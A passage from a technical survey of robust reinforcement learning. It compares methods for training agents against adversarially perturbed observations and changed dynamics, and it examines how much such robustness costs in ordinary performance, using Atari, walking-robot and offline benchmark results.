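- When the agent sees ν(s), the ordinary optimal policy chooses an action that is optimal in ν(s). By the assumption, this action is also optimal in the true state s. The agent therefore acts optimally whatever the opponent shows it, and earns the optimal return V⋆(s).
- Any other memoryless policy, combined with the opponent's choice of readings, behaves like some policy that sees the true states. No such policy can earn more than V⋆(s).

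Li and colleagues give a longer argument that uses action values. Let Q⋆(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the usual equation for Q⋆, the agent takes the best action in the next state. In their robust version, the opponent chooses a reading of that state and the agent takes the action that looks best under that reading. The assumption makes the opponent's choice irrelevant, so Q⋆ solves both equations. They also show that no policy has higher action values than Q⋆ under its own worst readings.

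The assumption fails in the three-state example because the best action is A₂ in S₁ and A₁ in S₂, and the opponent can make either state look like the other. The question is how often similar failures occur in realistic problems.

### A car near the end of a wall

Suppose a car drives beside a wall and is meant to turn as soon as the wall ends. Turning past the end earns a return of 10, and turning before it causes a crash and earns −20. Driving on to the next opening earns 8 from any position. When the car has to decide, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 m before the wall's end to 1 m past it, and its sensor can be off by up to 10 cm.

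With accurate readings, the best policy turns if the car is past the end. But the opponent can make a position 5 cm before the end look like one 5 cm past it, and these two positions need different actions. A more cautious policy waits for a reading of at least 10 cm past the end, so it never crashes:

| Policy | Return with accurate readings | Return with worst readings | Drop | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
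| Turn at any reading past the end | 9.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Turn at readings of 10 cm or more past the end | 8.9 | 8.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Never turn | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The consistency assumption fails at 10% of positions, and the ordinary optimum no longer has the best worst-case performance. Still, the cautious policy loses only 0.1 on the target. With accurate readings, it makes a worse choice only in the first 10 cm past the wall, which is 5% of positions, and loses 2 each time.

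Shrinking the permitted error makes the exceptions rarer but can't remove them. If the assumption held at every position, any two positions 10 cm apart would have the same best action. Twenty such steps cover the range, so a single action would be best everywhere. The same argument applies to any connected set of states, so the assumption, taken literally, covers only problems in which the agent doesn't need its sensors.

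Li and colleagues acknowledge exceptions but argue that they are very rare. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that, if Q⋆ is continuous almost everywhere, every exceptional state lies within the permitted error of a state where optimal actions tie or where Q⋆ has one of a few unusual jumps. They estimate that the volume of the exceptional set is roughly on the order of the permitted error raised to the power d, where d is the number of state dimensions.

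Their corollary proves this rate when Q⋆ is continuous and there are only finitely many ties. But ties normally form a whole boundary where the best action changes. In a room of 10 m by 10 m, a single tied point with an error of 10 cm exposes about 0.03 square metres. A straight boundary across the room exposes 2 square metres, or 2% of the floor, and this share shrinks only in proportion to the error. Even a small region can also be visited often, because a car that has to pass the end of the wall on every trip spends time near the boundary each time.

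The assumption is more plausible for the video games in Li and colleagues' experiments. The opponent can change each pixel by at most one grey level, or 1/255 of its range. Two game situations that call for different moves will usually differ by far more than that in at least some pixels. An agent can then still identify the true situation from the perturbed image, and one that does so need not perform any worse.

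### Why ordinary training still produces fragile agents

Agents that train for ordinary return aren't robust in such games, even if the ordinary optimum is. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates Q⋆ and takes the action with the highest estimate. In tests by Li and colleagues, a standard DQN won at Pong by the maximum margin of 21 points with accurate images and lost by 21 with perturbed ones.

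They attribute this to standard training, which makes the average error in the estimates small but allows large errors in a few places. In the wall example, suppose the network ranks the wrong action first in a strip 0.1 mm wide every 10 cm. These strips cover 0.1% of positions, so they hardly affect the average error or the ordinary return. But every position has a strip within 10 cm, so the opponent can make the car choose wrongly anywhere. Li and colleagues prove that in some problems this can happen with any nonzero average error, however small.

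A limit on the largest error rules this out. If no estimate is off by more than δ, the network can't reverse the order of two actions whose true values differ by more than 2δ. In the wall example, the two actions differ by at least 2 at every position, so the network always ranks them correctly if δ is below 1. The positions within 10 cm of the wall's end remain exposed, because even a perfect estimate of Q⋆ doesn't help there. The theorem of Li and colleagues also leaves such a region exposed. In their example, it shrinks to twice the permitted error plus a term that vanishes with δ.

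A training program doesn't know Q⋆, so it can't measure how far its estimates are from it. It can measure the Bellman error, which is the difference between the estimate for a state and action and the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. If the largest Bellman error is e, the estimates are within e/(1 − γ) of Q⋆. No general guarantee of this kind holds for the average Bellman error. When γ = 0.99, the bound is 100e, so the largest Bellman error has to be very small for the guarantee to be useful.

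Li and colleagues' method, CAR-DQN, approximates the largest Bellman error. For each recorded step, it searches the permitted images for the one with the largest error. It then gives more weight to the steps where that error is large.

### Scores in four video games

The table gives average scores over 50 games, first with accurate images and then with images that an attack has perturbed by at most one grey level. SA-DQN, an earlier method from Zhang and colleagues, penalises the network if a permitted perturbation could change its preferred action. Both robust methods have several versions, and the two shown use the same kind of search for harmful perturbations.

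| Game | Standard DQN | SA-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 33.6 / 23.4 | 34.0 / 33.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,249 / 966 | 1,307 / 1,243 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 33,380 / 20,482 | 49,700 / 43,286 |

The robust agents' score of 21 in Pong is the highest possible, so they have no target loss there. The optimal scores in the other games are unknown, so the only available comparison is with the standard DQN. CAR-DQN scored about the same as the standard DQN in Freeway and 10 points (0.8%) lower in BankHeist. SA-DQN scored about 5% lower than the standard DQN in BankHeist and 20% lower in RoadRunner.

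CAR-DQN scored 8,208 points more than the standard DQN in RoadRunner, which shows that the standard agent was well below the optimum. Some of this gain may come from extra training, since the robust methods started from a trained standard network and continued for another 4.5 million steps. In a separate comparison, a network that minimised the average Bellman error scored 43,795 with accurate images and 0 under attack, while a version of CAR-DQN scored 49,500 with accurate images and 48,230 under attack.

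That comparison changes two things, because CAR-DQN both searches around each image for the worst one and gives more weight to steps with large errors. Li and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the search but weights all steps equally. It scored 40,890 in RoadRunner with accurate images and 36,760 under attack, and it was nearly as robust as the full method in the other games. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from the search. The extra weight on large errors raises both scores in RoadRunner.

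Li and colleagues take the close match between scores under accurate and attacked observations as support for their assumption. The match is good evidence that one policy can do well under both conditions in these four games, but it offers little evidence about a car near the end of a wall, where the sensor error is large enough to hide which action is right.

### Limits on the drop

Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues bounds how much an opponent can reduce a given policy's return, even when the consistency assumption fails. The bound depends on how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the accurate reading and the most disruptive permitted reading. If those probabilities are always similar, the opponent can reduce the return only slightly.

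Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct an error in that theorem and tighten it. Let R be the largest reward in absolute size, and let c be the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities, averaged over the states the agent visits with accurate readings. Their limit is

J(π) − W(π) ≤ [2R/(1 − γ)²] × c.

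Zhang and colleagues had used the largest distance at any state instead of the average, with a factor of 2R × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]. The first 1 in that factor should have been 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the original factor is 182 and the corrected one is 200.

The original and corrected limits differ only slightly, but the original can fail. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, and −1 on that step and every later one. With accurate readings, it never errs and its return is 10. With the worst readings, it errs with probability 0.001 at each step, which lowers its return by 0.198. This drop exceeds the original limit of 0.182 but is within the corrected limit of 0.200.

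Both versions quickly become less informative as γ rises. Returns can't differ by more than 2R/(1 − γ), and the corrected limit exceeds this once c is above 1 − γ. For a deterministic policy, c is the share of visited states in which the opponent can change the action. With γ = 0.99, the corrected limit therefore gives no information if the opponent can change the action in more than 1% of visited states.

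Andam and colleagues derive a second limit that takes into account how much the changed actions matter. The advantage of an action is the return it adds compared with the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Let M be the largest advantage in absolute size. Then

J(π) − W(π) ≤ [average disadvantage of the actions under the worst readings]/(1 − γ) + [2γM/(1 − γ)²] × c.

With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and c = 0.01, the reward-based limit is 2. If no action changes the return by more than 0.05, the advantage-based limit is at most 0.10. Radial, an existing training method, is designed to reduce the average disadvantage, so the formula gives a reason to combine Radial with a penalty on c.

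Andam and colleagues give a similar formula for WocaR-RL, a method that favours actions with a high return under attack. This formula adds nothing to the limit on the drop. By a standard identity, its first term is exactly minus the drop, and its second term is twice the reward-based limit, so moving the drop to the other side and halving gives the reward-based limit again.

### Training with a penalty, and what a small drop can hide

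The limits suggest a way to train. At each visited state, the program estimates how far a permitted reading could shift the agent's action probabilities and subtracts a penalty for that shift from the training objective. Zhang and colleagues apply this to several algorithms, including PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. They compared it with ordinary PPO and with agents that received attacked observations throughout training. The scores are averages over 50 runs of simulated walking robots, with accurate readings and under the strongest of five attacks:

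| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Trained under attack | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 6.1 / 3.6 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −113 / −115 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 141 / 113 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The Hopper agent trained under attack has by far the smallest drop of the three, at 2.5 points, but it is useless because its target loss is at least 3,500. Any agent that ignores its observations has a drop of zero, because false readings cannot influence it, and so it satisfies every limit in the previous section. If the designer sets the penalty weight too high, training will push the agent towards such a policy.

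The agents with the penalty avoided this. They scored higher than ordinary PPO even with accurate readings, so ordinary PPO was below the optimum. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per method and found a consistent gain under attack. The gain with accurate readings was clearest for Humanoid, which has 376 state variables and is hard to train. But with another algorithm, DDPG, the penalty lowered the Hopper score with accurate readings from 3,302 to 3,068 in one version and 3,128 in the other.

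The value of this protection depends on the errors the designer expects. Ordinary PPO's score in Hopper fell from 3,168 to 2,915 under random perturbations, but to 733 under the strongest attack. A designer who expects only random sensor noise of this size therefore gains much less from robust training than one who expects such attacks.

### Training with a limit on the drop

The penalty weight is hard to choose, so Andam and colleagues replace it with a limit on the drop:

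maximise J(π) among the policies with J(π) − W(π) ≤ η × |J(π_k)|.

Here π_k is the current policy and η is the tolerance, so η = 0.2 allows a drop of up to 20%. The program can't calculate the drop, so it uses one of the upper limits above instead. It adjusts the penalty weight during training, much as the ranked training of Jarne Ornia and colleagues adjusts its multiplier μ.

Ranked training limits the loss with accurate readings, though, while the limit here applies only to the drop and so does not bound the target loss. If the ordinary optimum already satisfies the limit, the loss is zero. In the three-state example with runs that start in S₁, a memoryless policy that avoids any drop earns at most 61 with accurate readings, so a tolerance of zero would mean a target loss of at least 39.

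The practical algorithm doesn't guarantee that the drop stays within the tolerance either. It leaves out the terms that account for the change from one policy to the next, and Andam and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the drop can then exceed the tolerance. For the version based on rewards, the bound is 4R/(1 − γ)² times the average change in action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a change of 0.01, the bound is 400, which is uninformative because returns can't differ by more than 200.

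The tests used three simulated robots and 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot. A score under attack is only an upper estimate of the true worst-case score, so using many attackers makes the results more reliable. Each cell gives the score with accurate readings and the lowest score across three families of attack. "SA" is the penalty from Zhang and colleagues, and "RaC" marks the new methods with constraints. RaC-Mono is a variant designed to keep the worst-case return from falling during training, instead of limiting the drop.

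| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
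| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

In HalfCheetah, Radial's score drops the least under attack, by less than 1%, but it is also the lowest with accurate readings. A designer who ranked the methods by their drop would pick Radial, even though four other methods score higher both with accurate readings and under attack.

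The tolerance poorly predicted how far scores fell under attack. Judging by the scores that Andam and colleagues report for each tolerance, the RaC-SA agent for Hopper was trained with a tolerance of 20% and the one for HalfCheetah with 50%. Under attack, the Hopper agent's score fell by 53% and the HalfCheetah agent's by less than 4%. The comparison isn't exact, since the tolerance applies to discounted returns of a randomised policy and the scores are undiscounted totals of a deterministic one.

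Andam and colleagues did not include an agent trained only for ordinary return, so the target loss can't be calculated from their table. The gap between an agent's score and the best score on the same robot, both with accurate readings, is a rough minimum for that loss, because the optimum is at least as high as the best score. The agents that scored highest under attack were RaC-SA in HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial in Hopper and Walker2d. With accurate readings, they scored 16%, 26% and 13% below the best agent on the same robot. These gaps depend partly on how the team picked its agents. For each method, the team kept the training runs that did well with accurate readings, then reported the one that did best under attack. Another agent from the same runs might have lost less on the target and offered somewhat less protection.

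## What trained agents score with and without changed dynamics

Some agents trained against false readings scored higher than ordinary agents even when the readings were accurate. Tests with changed dynamics, such as a heavier body or a slippery floor, can also show whether robust training lowers scores on the target distribution, as it can in theory.

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) shows the expected pattern in a small simulated task with five states, five actions and three steps. The non-robust policy's return dropped sharply as the test conditions moved away from the training conditions, and every robust policy beat it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. At smaller perturbations, not every robust policy did. The pattern is harder to find with large neural networks, because the non-robust baseline may itself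 be far below the optimum.

### Twenty methods on the same tests

The main comparison in *RobustRLlib* covers 14 robust methods and six standard ones. Online methods learn by acting in a simulator, and offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Each group has six tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand, mazes and a racing car.

The team trained each method five times, froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. The 220 changed conditions fall into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, motor strength or a feature of the robot's build by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe level by 0.6 or 1.4.

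To compare tasks, the team rescaled returns so that a low reference return, often that of a random policy, scores 0 and a high one, such as an expert's, scores 100. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the two reference returns are −20 and 3,234, so a return of 2,000 scores about 62.

At the mildest level, the robust methods as a group scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones. At the most severe level, both groups scored much lower, and the robust methods led by 5.1 points. The lead was largest near ordinary conditions, where it should have been smallest if robustness lowered scores there. This is indirect evidence against a large general loss on the undisturbed task.

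The evidence is weaker than it looks because the mildest level is sometimes a large change. In one arm-reaching task, it cuts motor strength to 40% of normal. Some robust agents had also trained under similar changes. For the walking robots, domain randomisation varied the physical parameters by up to 10% during training, the same range as the mildest level.

The robust methods also tended to start from stronger learning algorithms. *RobustRLlib* therefore compares each robust method with its own base algorithm where it can. The table gives average gains in points over the changed conditions, with 95% intervals for the comparison with the base algorithm:

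| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over all standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, disturbed training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

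The methods in the last row train on future events that a learned model generates. All three build on the same base algorithm, which accounts for most of their 9.8-point lead over the standard methods. The robust addition accounts for only 2.5 points of that lead.

These averages leave out the undisturbed condition, so they can't show how often a robust method beats, matches or trails its base algorithm there. The gains under changed conditions can't show this either, because an agent could gain 6 points on average across those conditions and still lose 3 on the target.

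Some of the comparisons are also unequal. ATLA, which trains an agent against an adversary that learns to falsify its observations, had about 5 million training steps, while its base algorithm PPO had 2 million. The team kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it. One version of ATLA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which the PPO agent lacks. That version's advantage over PPO may therefore come from the adversary, the memory or the extra training.

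### When the target covers the whole uncertainty set

If the designer thinks every model in the uncertainty set is equally likely, the average return over the set is the return on the target distribution. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) reports both this average and the worst-case return for 11 simulated robot tasks. In each task, the friction, the robot's mass and sometimes a third parameter are uncertain. The averages come from grids of 100 or 1,000 models, and each method had ten training runs.

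The scores compare each method with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control that trained only on the default model:

- M2TD3 trains a TD3 agent against the model in the set that seems worst for it at the time. SoftM2TD3 relaxes this to improve the average.
- RARL (Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) trains a second agent to disturb the first one.
- Domain randomisation trains on models drawn at random from the set.
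- IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search) is the method that Zouitine and colleagues propose.

A score of 0 equals TD3, and a difference of 1 equals the gap between TD3 and M2TD3 on that task. The first two columns of figures are averages over the 11 tasks:

| Method | Worst-case score | Average score | Tasks with a higher average than TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 8 |
| SoftM2TD3 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 9 |
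| RARL | 0.00 | −1.71 | 2 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.70 | 1.21 | 11 |
| IWOCS | 1.88 | 3.01 | 10 |

Domain randomisation is the natural non-robust baseline for this target because it maximises the average return over the set. M2TD3 did better than domain randomisation in the worst case but had a lower average on eight of the 11 tasks, which is the trade-off the theory predicts. Comparing M2TD3 only with TD3 would hide this trade-off, because TD3 was not trained for this target.

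IWOCS had a higher average than domain randomisation on nine of the 11 tasks, and a much better worst case. The domain randomisation agents must therefore have been well below the optimum on those tasks.

IWOCS avoids training one agent against a constantly changing opponent. It works as follows:

1. The program trains a default policy by domain randomisation.
2. It searches the uncertainty set for the model in which the current policy does worst.
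3. It trains an ordinary agent for that model alone, with the model held fixed.
4. In each state, it compares the return estimates of the specialists that know the state, and follows the specialist with the lowest estimate. If no specialist knows the state, it uses the default policy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the search finds no model worse than the estimates predict, or the training budget runs out.

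Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the default policy helps explain the high average. In models far from the worst case, the robot often reaches states that no specialist has seen, so the program uses the default policy, which was trained for average performance. They also suggest that a collection of specialists avoids the compromises a single policy has to make.

The comparison doesn't isolate these effects, because IWOCS uses SAC, a learning algorithm that rewards some randomness in the agent's actions, while most of the other methods use TD3 or a closely related algorithm. Zouitine and colleagues also took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of retraining the agents, although they matched the number of training steps.

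Averages of rescaled scores can also exaggerate differences. The unit of measurement is the gap between TD3's and M2TD3's averages, which was small on one task with a four-legged robot, so RARL scored −8.94 there. Without that task, RARL's mean would be −0.98 instead of −1.71.

The target distribution is questionable in some of these tasks. For the four-legged robot, the set includes models with almost no mass or friction, in which the robot moves chaotically. Few engineers would consider such a model as likely as the default one. If the target distribution is concentrated near the default model, ranking agents by their average score over the set could give the wrong order.

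### Early claims that robustness improves ordinary performance

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL, 2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that applies forces to the robot's body. They reported that these agents beat their baseline even without an adversary. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor made a similar claim in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), where the adversary alters the agent's actions.

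Later tests provide little support for RARL. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark for changed dynamics, reports that RARL had a better worst case than TD3 but a lower average over the uncertainty set in most environments. In the scores from Zouitine and colleagues, RARL had a lower average than TD3 on nine of 11 tasks and no overall advantage in the worst case.

These tests don't directly contradict the original claim, since they average scores over the set and don't isolate the undisturbed model. They also use a modified version of RARL. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), the source of the RARL scores that Zouitine and colleagues used, gives the adversary control over physical parameters instead of forces. It also replaces the original learning algorithm, TRPO, with DDPG to make the methods easier to compare. The paper argues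 that RARL is likely to be unstable because the agent's return estimates don't account for which model the adversary has chosen.

*RobustRLlib* keeps the external forces and runs RARL with PPO and TRPO. The PPO version is in the group that gained 6.6 points over its base algorithms under changed conditions. On the maze and racing tasks, however, the paper made training gentler by giving the adversary a warm-up period and a 25% to 50% chance of applying no force. The result therefore supports moderate adversarial training more than constant attack.

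Other robust methods have mixed results on the undisturbed task. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained all its agents with fixed, default physics. In two of the test environments, the non-robust method PolyGRAD scored slightly higher than the paper's robust method when the physics stayed the same, and lower when they changed. The theory would predict this small loss in exchange for protection if both agents were well trained.

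The loss can also be large. *DR-SAC* (2025), which proposes a robust version of SAC for fixed data, leaves RFQI, an earlier robust method, out of one comparison because it performed poorly in the nominal environment. The paper's own method did much better than SAC under some changes, scoring 35% higher, for example, when a length in one task changed by 20%. But readers who see only the methods left in such a comparison will underestimate how much robust training can lower scores in the nominal environment.

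### Gains and losses that come from training

A robust agent can beat its baseline on the target distribution only if the baseline was suboptimal there, as it was for the driving planner and some of the walking robots. Robust training can then improve the score in several ways.

A robust agent that trains for 5 million steps could beat a 2-million-step baseline even if the robust objective contributed nothing, because PPO agents in *RobustRLlib* were still improving between 1 million and 2 million steps. A fair test would also train the baseline for 5 million steps.

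Disturbances can also help an agent discover better actions. Suppose an agent has learned that moving left earns 1, and it never moves right, which would earn 5. If a disturbance reverses its action 5% of the time, in 1,000 runs it moves right about 50 times and sees the larger reward. It can then learn to move right, which raises its undisturbed return from 1 to 5. The gain comes from exploration, so a non-robust agent that explored more could get it too.

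Robust training can also make a policy smoother, so that it acts similarly in similar states. RORL, one of the offline methods in *RobustRLlib*, trains its return estimates and its policy to change little when the state changes slightly. Smoothing can remove mistakes that the network makes in parts of a region where the best action is the same throughout, but it can introduce mistakes near a boundary where the best action changes.

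Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, report a gain in ordinary return from a related form of caution. Their method keeps the environment unchanged and tries to prevent bad runs by maximising

J(π) − k × (the variance of the return between runs).

The number k sets how cautious the method is. In tests with simulated robots and Atari video games, the method did better in bad runs and had a higher expected return than existing policy-gradient methods.

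The objective can favour a policy with a lower expected return. With k = 0.5, a policy with a mean of 9 and a variance of 1 scores 8.5, while one with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4 scores 8. Choosing the first policy gives a target loss of at least 1. The reported gain therefore probably comes from better training. Zhao and colleagues note that unexpectedly bad runs can destabilise learning, but that too large a k limits exploration and can leave the agent with a mediocre policy.

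Training can cause losses that a maximin policy would not have. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) points out that an agent that learns in the nominal environment may rarely or never see the transitions that matter most in the worst case. It then has to estimate the harm from events it has hardly experienced. If it overestimates that harm, it may avoid a useful action that the true maximin policy would take.

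The "non-robust" baseline may also be partly robust. Zouitine and colleagues cite a proof that SAC's preference for random actions makes its policies robust to small changes around the training model. Comparing a robust version of SAC with ordinary SAC therefore measures the effect of additional robustness, and ordinary SAC may already lose some return on the target.

### Learning from fixed data without planning for the worst

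Designers have another reason for caution in offline learning, because the agent can't try anything new during training and many different environments may fit the recorded data equally well. A cautious method plans for the worst of these environments, or subtracts a penalty from the reward of actions whose results are uncertain.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues for averaging over the plausible environments instead. Its example is a choice between two slot machines, repeated 100 times. The data contain only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time, so nothing is known about the second.

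In the worst case, the second machine never pays out, so the maximin policy always plays the first and wins 50 times on average. An agent that maximises its average return will try the second machine for a while and then choose. A simple version plays the second machine ten times and stays with it if it pays out at least six times. Arithmetic gives the average number of wins:

| Second machine's chance of paying out | Always first machine | Try the second ten times | Best machine from the start |
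|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 50.0 |
| 0.8 | 50.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 50.0 | 60.2 | 62.5 |

Trying the second machine loses about 3 wins if that machine is bad on the target, while refusing to try it loses 30 if it is good. If all values are equally likely on the target, the cautious policy has a target loss of at least 10.2. The gain depends on memory, as in Grand-Clément's repeated choice between two actions.

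Ni and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of this problem and found the same pattern. The networks' outputs differed about ten times as much on the unseen machine as on the known one. With a large enough penalty for these differences, the agent always played the known machine, however good the unseen one was. Without the penalty, the agent did slightly worse than with it when the unseen machine was bad, and clearly better when it was good.

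In larger problems, a network may greatly overestimate the return of actions that never occur in the data, and without the penalty nothing stops the agent from choosing them. Ni and colleagues reduce this error by training the agent on long imagined runs. The estimated return is the sum of the imagined rewards plus γ^H times the network's estimate after H steps. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the end adds about 95 to the result if H is 5, about 37 if H is 100, and less than 1 if H is 500.

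The learned model has more chances to go wrong in long imagined runs, so the method, NEUBAY, trains several models and ends a run when their predictions differ too much. The runs often lasted between 64 and 512 steps. Versions with short runs failed because they severely overestimated returns.

Across 33 standard datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well overall as the leading cautious methods and set new best results on seven. It did best on realistic tasks with low-quality data, or with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of situations. In these cases, the recorded behaviour leaves the most room for improvement, which is consistent with the slot-machine example.

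These tests are directly relevant to target loss because they measure return in the environment the data came from. The overall tie suggests that caution often loses little return in practice, at least compared with the best available alternative. But it doesn't show that either approach is near-optimal, since the cautious methods may lose return by avoiding good actions and NEUBAY may lose a similar amount through errors in its models.

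Three of the standard offline methods in *RobustRLlib* are already cautious. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions, and the other two stay close to the actions in the data. The offline comparison is therefore largely between cautious methods and more cautious ones, which may be one reason the additional gains were small.

### Robots and the choice of target

For a robot that trains in simulation, the undisturbed simulator may not be the right target. One test in *RobustRLlib* simulates a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, controls the robot. Two of the test's disturbances come from logs of the physical robot, whose commands arrived 83 milliseconds late and contained noise of 0.020 radians. Both disturbances are at the second of four severity levels.

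If the physical robot always has this delay, the target is the simulator with the delay added. Suppose an ordinary policy scores 100 in the undisturbed simulator and 70 with the delay, while a robust policy scores 95 and 90. The robust policy scores 20 points higher on the target, despite losing 5 points on the undisturbed "nominal" task. Measuring the hardware before training can therefore reduce the loss by correcting the target, without changing the robust method.

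The test also shows how hard it is to guess which changes matter. The policy kept 95% of its undisturbed performance under the strongest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. A designer who built the uncertainty set around gravity could give up ordinary performance without protecting the robot from its main weakness. These figures compare one policy's performance with and without disturbances, measured by how closely it follows recorded demonstrations, and are not target losses.

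In another simulated task, where a robot arm opens a drawer, domain randomisation and SPiDR, a robust method with explicit safety limits, both had a success rate of 99.6%. But domain randomisation never kept the strain on the robot's joints within the permitted budget, while SPiDR did in 84% of episodes. The two policies look equally good if the return counts only opened drawers, so if joint damage matters to the designer, the return has to include it before anyone can judge the target loss.

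### What a score comparison can establish

The optimum is unknown here too, so the best score gives only a lower bound on the other methods' target loss. On one HalfCheetah task from Zouitine and colleagues, M2TD3 averaged 1.00 and IWOCS averaged 2.11. M2TD3 therefore fell at least 1.11 short of the optimum, more than it had gained over TD3. IWOCS had nearly the best score on the task, but its loss could still be large.

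Chance differences between training runs make small losses hard to rule out. Suppose the scores of separate runs have a standard deviation of 10% of the mean. With five runs per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 6.3%, so a loss of 10% could easily go unnoticed. Reducing that standard error to 0.5%, enough for a reasonably reliable test for a loss of 1%, would take about 800 runs per method.

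More runs don't make a comparison fair if the methods had unequal training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids much of this problem by training an ordinary agent once and adding robustness only when the agent chooses its actions. The same trained agent serves as the baseline. A third version plans ahead the same way without the robust adjustment, which separates the effect of planning from the effect of the adjustment. The paper also takes its changes in mass and friction for Hopper from Pinto and colleagues, so the changes weren't picked to suit its own method.

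Worst-case scores have the opposite bias, because tests usually cover a limited list of changes and the true worst case can be worse than anything on the list. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the "robust return" is an average over random changes that were not used in training. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) offers random disturbances as an easier test and disturbances chosen by an attacker as a harder one.

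Combined disturbances are also harder for agents to handle. In *RobustRLlib*, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their undisturbed scores when several kinds of change occurred together. Testing one change at a time would have made these methods look much more robust.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses a more demanding test, which freezes the trained agent and trains a new adversary specifically against it. An agent that has only learned to resist the adversary it trained with is likely to do badly against the new one. Like any score under attack, the result is still only an upper estimate of the worst-case return. A designer who accepts a 5% loss on the target for a measured 30% gain in the worst case may therefore get less protection than the test suggests.
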